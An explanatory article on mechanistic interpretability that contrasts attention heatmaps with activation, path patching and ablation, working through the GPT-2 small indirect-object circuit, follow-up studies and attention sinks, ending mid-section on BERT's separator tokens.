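# Attention patterns and causal patching effects in transformer circuit analysis

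## What does an attention pattern show, and what does patching measure?

Attention patterns and activation patching are two tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a neural network's internal values to try to work out how it produces its output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Claude and most other large language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, which copy information from some positions in a text to others. For any given text, each head produces a table of weights, its attention pattern, which gives the share it took from each position. Anyone with access to the model can plot this table as a heatmap in seconds, and the heatmap often suggests an explanation of what the head does. Activation patching takes more work. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and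 measures how much the output changes.

Researchers use attention patterns and patching to trace circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that account for one behaviour. The standard example is the circuit for the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. They use IO for the position of the indirect object's name (Mary), S1 and S2 for the first and second mentions of the subject (John), and END for the last token, where the model has to produce its answer.

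### Inside one attention head

Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before the transformer runs. The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at END into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Larger logits mean higher probabilities.

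Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component, work within a single position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel through which all layers pass their results. It adds that some of the stream's space at each position is probably reserved for information about other tokens. The vector at "John" may therefore contain a good deal of information that did not come from the word "John".

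A head starts from the vector $x_i$ at each position and multiplies it by three learned matrices, to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$, the attention pattern is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by their sum, so every row adds up to 1, and a mask hides all positions after $i$. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, which a rescaling of the weights can absorb.) The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$:

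$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

It adds this vector to the residual stream at position $i$.

The second formula splits the head into two parts. Within the head, the pattern $A$ depends only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which form the QK circuit. What the head writes after reading from position $j$ depends on the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit. Changing $W_V$ can therefore completely change what the head writes without changing its heatmap.

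As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head at END reads from only three positions, the first token of the sentence, "Mary" and "John", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the OV circuit then maps the first token to 0, "Mary" to +3 and "John" to −1, where positive values favour the right answer. The head's contribution is 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 3 − 0.09 × 1, or about 0.63. All of the positive contribution comes from "Mary", which gets about a quarter of the attention, while the first token adds nothing despite getting two thirds of it. A token like this is called an attention sink.

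Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. They imagine running the model once, storing every head's pattern, and running it again with the stored patterns instead of computing new ones. In the simplified transformers they study, which have no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because only the first run computes where to attend. In a model with several layers, the circuits still affect one another, since later heads compute their queries, keys and values from a stream that earlier heads have written to. An earlier head's output can alter a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what the later head moves.

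Even a correct reading of a pattern doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a sentence about "Aunt Sally" with the name "Sally". Their earlier method, which froze the attention patterns, produced a graph with a strong link from the first "Sally" straight to the answer. They say this was not a useful explanation because it didn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other token. Their new method breaks each attention score, before the softmax, into interactions between features of the residual stream at the two positions. They acknowledge that the scores are only part of the explanation, since positions compete in the softmax. In the invented example above, a higher score for "John" would lower the weight on "Mary" even if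 nothing changed at "Mary".

### Patching and ablation

A patching experiment needs a number to represent the model's output. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of it, so a component that adds 1 to the difference tends to do so regardless of what other components add. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits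 equally, such as that of a component that promotes names in general.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the basic recipe as three runs. The first takes a clean prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the internal values. The second takes a corrupted prompt, also called the counterfactual, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's output with its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried something that matters for the answer. Writing LD for the logit difference, the size of the effect is

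$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full. With a clean difference of 3.5, a corrupted one of −3.5 and a patched one of 0, the score is 0.5. That number needs care: a patch that simply wrecked the model's preference between the two names would also produce a difference of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

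Patching can copy values in either direction, and the direction changes what it tests. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Suppose component C works only when both A and B supply the right input. Denoising A alone leaves B with its corrupted value, so the behaviour doesn't return and A looks irrelevant. Noising A alone makes C fail, so A looks essential. If C can work from either input, the results reverse, and noising A or B alone has no effect.

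Denoising can also miss earlier parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair by raising the model's score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the computation in earlier layers. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words. Related work has since adopted these terms, including *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers). It offers noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, with the preferred answer as the clean text and the rejected one as the corrupted text.

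Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. In zero ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, such as one head's output at END, and checks whether the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and Alice gives someone a drink. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a head is passing on a name, but loses which name it was.

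Edge knockout is a still finer intervention that leaves the head in place but blocks it at one position from attending to another chosen position, usually by setting that score to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights in the row then increase so that they still sum to 1. In the invented head from before, blocking attention to "Mary" lowers the head's contribution from 0.64 to −0.12, roughly as expected. Blocking attention to the first token instead, which contributed nothing, raises the contribution from 0.64 to 1.92, because "Mary" now gets 73% of the attention. So a knockout can have a large effect even when the blocked token supplied no information.

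### Direct and total effect

When a researcher patches one head and lets the rest of the model compute as usual, the change in the output is the head's total effect. This covers every route from the head to the logits, including routes through later heads. The direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later head. For example, if an early head only supplies part of the query that a later head uses to find "Mary", its direct effect is close to zero, but its total effect may be large because without it the later head attends to the wrong name. A later head can also compensate for a damaged earlier one, which is called self-repair, and this makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect.

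Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate such routes. It needs an original prompt, a new prompt, a sending head and a receiver. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the values.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head held at its stored original output. MLPs and normalisation steps recompute freely. The change can now reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
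3. Record what the receiver would have taken in during that run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, force the recorded value into the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect. If the receiver is the query input of a particular later head, the result is the effect the sender has by changing where that head attends. Wang and colleagues took their new prompts from the sentences with three unrelated names, so this is a noising experiment, and patching an important path lowers the logit difference.

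Patching whole components cannot distinguish some quite different arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two that give the same results when components A and B are patched. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

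### One run against two

An attention pattern shows the proportions in which a head mixed its inputs in one run on one text. A patching result compares two runs and depends on the counterfactual that the researcher chose. For example, a head at END might attend mainly to "store" and write a vector that makes a person's name more likely as the next word. If the counterfactual prompt only swaps Mary and John, the head writes nearly the same vector in both runs, so patching it gives a score near zero. Zero-ablating the same head might stop the model from predicting names at all, which would not contradict the heatmap or the patching score.

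For any pair of prompts, patching finds only components that handle what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle the difference between the two people, but misses those that make the answer a country, since that is the same in both. Heimersheim and Nanda also list several counterfactuals for the indirect-object task and the property that each one can trace. The table takes "John and Mary … John" as the clean order of names, with "Mary" as the answer.

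| Names in the counterfactual | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the answer is now John, who comes first | which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | the answer is now John, still in second place | which name it is, but not where it stands |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name occurs twice | machinery particular to the task, such as noticing a repeated name |
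| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names, and none occurs twice | every component the task involves |

Patching a head that passes on only the position of the repeated name would have an effect with the first of these counterfactuals but not with the second, although the head's attention on the clean sentence is the same in both experiments.

Patching results also depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda traced the indirect-object circuit twice, once by replacing the name at S2 with the other name and once by adding random noise to the vector for S2. For each of the three output measures they tried, patching identified different sets of heads under the two corruptions.

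Researchers can also combine the two tools by patching an early component and measuring a later head's attention weight on IO instead of the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for finding what controls that head. Any difference between the head's attention patterns with and without the patch then comes from the patch.

### The 2019 dispute

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains anything before circuit analysis of language models took shape. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers built on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. Attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. On movie-review sentences, their rank correlation with gradients was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace could also often shift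 attention to very different words and get nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the altered ones "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these altered weights came from no trained model, since Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. They added that a second explanation does not disprove the first. They also found that uniform weights did about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets (an F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964 on news articles), so results on those datasets could not settle the question. On others, the learned weights helped a simpler model that saw each word in isolation, which suggests that they were not arbitrary. *The elephant in the interpretability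 room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned such classifiers, which have a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers.

Researchers tracing a circuit ask whether one head, at one position, carries a particular piece of information from one other position that changes a particular output. They can test this for each pair of prompts, however they define an explanation, and they don't need any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to explain the whole prediction.

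Two of the earlier concerns still apply to transformer circuit analysis. Jain and Wallace suspected that their classifiers' attention was misleading because the recurrent network had already mixed information from all the words into each position. A transformer's residual stream also mixes information across positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to detaching attention weights from the network that computes them. Their objection applies to any intervention that forces in a value the model would not have produced, as zero ablation does and a knockout can.

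## How was the indirect-object circuit found, and what did attention contribute?

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output. They looked first for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the start of the sentence. In each round, they used path patching to narrow GPT-2 small's 144 heads to a few, guessed the function of those few from their attention patterns, and tested the guess with a further experiment. They chose the first heads without using attention patterns, but the patterns helped them decide where to search next.

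### The task and its averages

Wang and colleagues built the sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". They filled these at random with English first names, places and objects, all of them single tokens so that positions line up across sentences. Each template has an ABBA version, where the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John"), and a BABA version, where the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John").

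GPT-2 small does well on these sentences on average. Its mean logit difference was 3.56, it ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 cases, and it gave the indirect object an average probability of 49%. But its performance varies a good deal. In a companion post, *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, Wang's team reports a standard deviation of about 40% for the logit difference and says it has no good hypothesis to explain this. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that the BABA templates allow and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. The circuit therefore describes average behaviour, and it may fit some names and templates much better than others.

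Wang's team took the replacement values for path patching from the sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about the original names' identities and the repetition of one of them.

### Name mover heads

The first round tested the direct path from each head's output at END to the logits. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, made much difference. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally favour "Mary". Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues called the latter two heads negative name movers, because they lower the scores of the names they attend to.

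From the END position, the three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. This suggested that they attend to the right name and copy it to the output, hence the term "name movers". The attention pattern is evidence that they attend to the name, but not that they copy it. A head with the same attention weights could lower the name's score, as the negative heads do, or write something unrelated to names.

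One test of the second half used 500 sentences. For each name, Wang and colleagues compared the attention a head gave it with how far the head's output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81, so the heads do write more of a name when they attend to it more. Both numbers come from ordinary runs, however, and a correlation between them is weaker evidence than an intervention would be. (The comparison also ignores the rescaling that GPT-2 applies just before it computes the logits, though approximate corrections gave similar results.)

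The other test did not use the attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers are the best-supported class in the circuit, since path patching shows that they matter, the OV test shows that they copy, and the attention pattern shows which name they copy in a given sentence. They copy names in general, so whether the model answers "Mary" or "John" depends on where they attend.

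### S-inhibition heads

An earlier head can change where a name mover attends by changing either the query at END or the keys at the names. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the query. They argued that the key at "Mary" probably holds little task-specific information because the name appears early in the sentence, but they reported no patching experiment on the keys to test this.

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention away from IO and towards S1, John's first mention. The four heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to S1, and Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads. This shift under patching is stronger evidence of the heads' role than a single heatmap could give.

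The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention at END on S2, the second "John". This suggests that they copy the name "John" to END, where it steers the name movers away from any "John" in the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that they do this, and called it the token signal. But the vector at S2 also contains what earlier heads have written there, and the S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal as well. This signal encodes where the repeated name first appeared, and makes the name movers avoid that place whichever name is there. The companion post describes an early clue, which was that swapping head outputs between ABBA and BABA sentences caused a large drop in performance, although only the order of the names had changed.

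To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an original sentence but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a variant of the sentence. They let every later layer recompute, then measured the logit difference between the original answer and the original subject. They used six kinds of variant to cover the combinations. In the table, the original sentence has the names "Mary and John … John", and the last column gives the values from a simple formula fitted to the results.

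| Names in the variant | Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original (+1) | original (+1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated (0) | original (+1) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted (−1) | original (+1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | original (+1) | inverted (−1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
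| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated (0) | inverted (−1) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted (−1) | inverted (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The formula is

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ and $S_{\text{tok}}$ are the numbers in brackets in the table. Its mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. Inverting the position signal moves the result by about 4.6, and inverting the token signal by about 2.0. In the fourth row the heads pass on the right name with the wrong place, and the model now prefers "John". With both signals inverted, the name movers attend to S1 and copy it, and the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. The fitted value is too low in every row, by 0.28 on average, so adding a small constant in favour of "Mary" would improve the formula.

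Attention maps would not have revealed the position signal. All six variants are ordinary indirect-object sentences, so the S-inhibition heads should attend mainly to S2 in each. Their heatmaps would look much alike for the variant that gives 3.55 and the one that gives −3.16, because the difference lies in the vector at S2 and in what the heads copy from it. The heads also carry the position of S1 to END without attending directly to S1. Someone who followed the strongest weights back from END would reach S2, and could then find other heads that attend from S2 to S1. That would connect the right positions, but it would not show that the link carries position more than name.

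### The heads that write at S2

Because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, Wang and colleagues searched there next. They tested every head at S2 by patching its path into the S-inhibition heads' values, which had mattered more than the keys or queries. Four heads had a clear effect, and all four normally helped the model reach the right answer. The patching scores alone gave no reason to divide these heads into types, but their attention patterns differed. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1, the token just after S1.

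Wang and colleagues called the first pair duplicate-token heads because they attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The other pair has the attention pattern of induction heads, which researchers already knew from other models. In text of the form "A B … A", an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the score for B as the next token. It can find B because an earlier head writes information about each token at the position that follows it, so the induction head's query for "A" matches the key at "B". In the indirect-object sentences, A is "John" and B is the word after the first "John".

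If heads 5.5 and 6.9 work as induction heads, some earlier head must write "John" into their keys at S1+1. Path patching into those keys found two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11, called previous-token heads because they attend mainly to the token immediately before. This is one of the better uses of attention in the study, because the attention patterns suggested a known mechanism, which implied a connection that patching then found. The circuit uses the induction heads in an unusual way, to point to S1 instead of to predict the next word.

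As a further check, Wang and colleagues repeated a sequence of 100 random tokens and measured where each head attended in the second half. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that copy, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the preceding token. So the heads attend in the same way on text without names or grammar. The induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to the correct next token.

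The random-token test measures only the duplicate-token heads' attention, not what they write. Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether these heads' OV matrices copy positional information, but ran out of time. They got better evidence from patching. When they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, it fell less than 8% as much. The position signal therefore comes from these earlier heads, and the token signal presumably comes from the name at S2 itself.

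The first ablation method nearly hid this part of the circuit. According to the companion post, the team initially replaced heads' outputs with their averages over indirect-object sentences, and found that ablating the induction and duplicate-token heads this way had little effect. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. Averaging over sentences with three different names removed the information about repetition too.

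The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and the weaker 0.10 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and the weaker 5.8 and 5.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
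| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | varies |

The weaker heads have more diffuse attention patterns. The backup name movers take over when the main ones are missing, and Wang and colleagues found the backups only after knocking out the main three.

### What the position signal consists of

Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the position signal is. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions, S1 and S2, because the logit difference barely moved (3.56 before patching, 3.57 after) when they lengthened the start of the sentences without changing that distance.

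The results in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) suggest instead that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name had been on. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item has one meaning. Kissane's team removed these items one at a time from the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. Removing any one of three items noticeably lowered the logit difference, and all three responded to a repeated name that had earlier stood just before or just after "and".

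They tested this without the autoencoder. At S2, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from sentences that had new names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the average logit difference, where 0% is the result of removing the outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Since the first replacement changed the distance between S1 and S2, distance can't be the main content of the signal. The second result suggests that the circuit relies on a particular way of joining two names, which all of the original templates share.

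The finding also fits the induction heads' attention to S1+1. The token after "John" is "and" when he is named first, as in "John and Mary", and a verb such as "went" when he is named second. The attention pattern shows which position the heads read from, but Kissane and colleagues needed patching experiments to show which property of that position matters.

### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

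To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, a measure they call faithfulness. This result is less impressive given that a simpler circuit, with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

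They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the circuit and the full model should perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, such as all the name movers, while the simpler circuit failed. But a greedy search, which added heads to the set one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the same percentage as the faithfulness score, by coincidence). One of these sets contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why it mattered. The circuit did no better than the simpler one on the greedy test. Every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference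 in some combination, so the main concern is what the circuit leaves out.

The circuit was deliberately limited to attention heads, and the MLPs stayed intact throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Attention patterns can't help explain the MLPs' role, since MLPs don't move information between positions.

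In a comment under the companion post, a member of the team reports a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. With all MLPs running normally, the circuit recovered 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57%. A version that permitted fewer connections recovered 22%. The difference between 87% and 50% comes partly from what counts as "the rest of the model", so neither number alone is a good summary of how much the circuit explains.

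### When the indirect object's name appears twice

The circuit finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, so it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the model did slightly better than usual and made the mistake 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

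On these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. Reading from the repeated "Mary" might lead them to steer the name movers away from her too, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The earlier patching results don't settle it, because neither the original sentences nor the three-name ones mention the indirect object twice. The prediction was a modest success for the circuit, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The companion post says that one of the team took about an hour to come up with them.

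### Other models

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. Again, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. This suggests that name movers like those in GPT-2 small do not fully explain how the larger model does the task. Searching only for heads that attend from END to a name would have missed those that did not attend to the names.

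Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the full circuit in GPT-2 medium. They used path patching in the same order, but their two example prompts differ only in which name is repeated, rather than introducing three new names. They found mover heads that attend to the indirect object and copy it. Three inhibition heads change the movers' queries. These are 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper lists as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others. Induction and duplicate-token heads supply the inhibition heads' values. Both models therefore have the same types of heads, connected in the same way.

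The clearest difference is negative mover 19.1, which had the largest effect of any head in the path patching. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to the indirect object, which is the right answer, and lower its score. Head 19.1 attends to S2 and lowers the subject's score, which helps. Merullo and colleagues found that the main heads controlling where 19.1 attends were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, a mostly different set from those that control the other movers. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 had no obvious attention pattern, so the heatmaps didn't help explain the connections that path patching had found.

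Merullo and colleagues also showed that part of the circuit works on a different problem, in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time, though it always answered with one of the three colours. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the indirect-object circuit, but the inhibition heads spread their attention over several colours, including the correct one. When they forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. This supports the inhibition heads' role better than a matching heatmap would, because the experimenters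 set the attention themselves and observed the effects.

For the two largest GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues traced only direct effects on the logits. Mover heads were again among the most important, but which heads mattered varied more between the two tasks. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for names and the ten for colours did not overlap.

### Re-examinations from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work treats the published circuit as a fixed reference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the position and token signals, with their coefficients of 2.31 and 0.99, as its causal model of the task, and searches for those signals in every subset of the four S-inhibition heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit's heads to test a theory about interventions.

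Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, asked whether GPT-2 small uses the same indirect-object circuit for every sentence. Their method, ACC++, uses one ordinary run of the model and no patching. It starts with a head that attends from one position to another and splits the residual stream at those positions into the outputs of earlier components. It also splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. It then removes contributions along these directions, starting with the most influential, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the ones the head needed to attend there. Repeating this for the earlier heads produces a separate circuit for each sentence.

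The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA, with no clear division by wording. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both, but the signals that direct its attention differ strongly. In BABA sentences, where the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark its name with a feature automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair", which causes 9.9 to attend to it. S-inhibition head 8.6 directs attention away from the subject. In ABBA sentences, the signals are more general cues about structure and repetition. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from a different family, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

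These results bear on the assumption that the keys at the indirect object hold little that matters for the task. Head 9.9 matches a mark on the name itself, and that mark enters through the key. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders and looked only at the name movers' queries, so their method could not have found the mark. The companion post had already suggested that circuits might differ between templates. Kissane's finding about "and" also suggests that a name's position in the pair matters.

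In ACC++, one language model described the signals and another judged the descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. By their own criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and it defines importance by the effect on an attention weight rather than on the answer. However, Franco's team also removed some of the signals and found that this often changed performance on the indirect-object task, and the circuits overlap heavily with those from patching. An attention weight can be a good place to start a causal explanation if someone also checks whether the head that produced it matters for the output.

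## Why can a head attend strongly to a token and change nothing?

An attention weight doesn't measure the size of the vector a head takes from a position, the direction in which that vector moves the output, or whether any later component uses it. So a head can put most of its attention on one token and barely affect the answer, for at least three reasons. The token's value vector may be close to zero, as it usually is at an attention sink. The head may write a large vector that the behaviour under study doesn't use. Or the head's attention may shift between two prompts because earlier layers have already written the relevant difference into the residual stream, while the head's output adds nothing that later layers need. Backup heads, which have little effect until a researcher removes the heads they stand in for, are a separate problem.

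### A sink in numbers

Suppose a head at END reads from three positions in an indirect-object sentence: the first token, the indirect object's name (IO) and the subject's name (S). The numbers are again invented. The third column gives what the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to each position in turn.

| Position | Attention weight | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution |
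|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| IO | 0.08 | 6 | 0.480 |
| S | 0.02 | −6 | −0.120 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.378 |

The first token gets 90% of the attention but supplies only about 5% of the total contribution. If a researcher sets its value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged, the total only falls to 0.360.

Suppose the researcher instead knocks out the head's attention to the first token. The freed weight goes to the names, as in the earlier knockout example, so IO gets 0.8 and S gets 0.2. The contribution becomes 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, nearly ten times the original.

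The softmax formula shows how an almost empty token can matter this much. Let $c$ be the attention score of the first token and $v_0$ its effect per unit of attention, and let $s_j$ and $v_j$ be the same quantities for the names. Then

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{e^{c}\,v_0 + \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{c} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

When $v_0$ is close to zero, $c$ affects the output almost only through the denominator, where it scales down everything else the head reads. Raising $c$ by 1 in the example cuts the contribution from 0.378 to 0.16, and lowering it by 1 raises the contribution to 0.85, although nothing at the names changes. The sink therefore works as a gate, which an earlier component can open or close by changing the query at END, without changing the vector at either name.

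Ordinary patching is a poor way to test a sink's value vector. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. If the clean and counterfactual prompts begin with the same token, the value vector there is identical in both runs, and patching it has zero effect however large it is. Zeroing the vector instead would distinguish a token that contributes nothing from one that makes a large constant contribution.

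### The separator token in BERT

Researchers ran into this problem before anyone had traced the indirect-object circuit. BERT, a 2018 Google model, reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. Its input has a special separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran a version with 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators, whereas two separators in 128 tokens would get about 1/64 if the heads spread their attention evenly.

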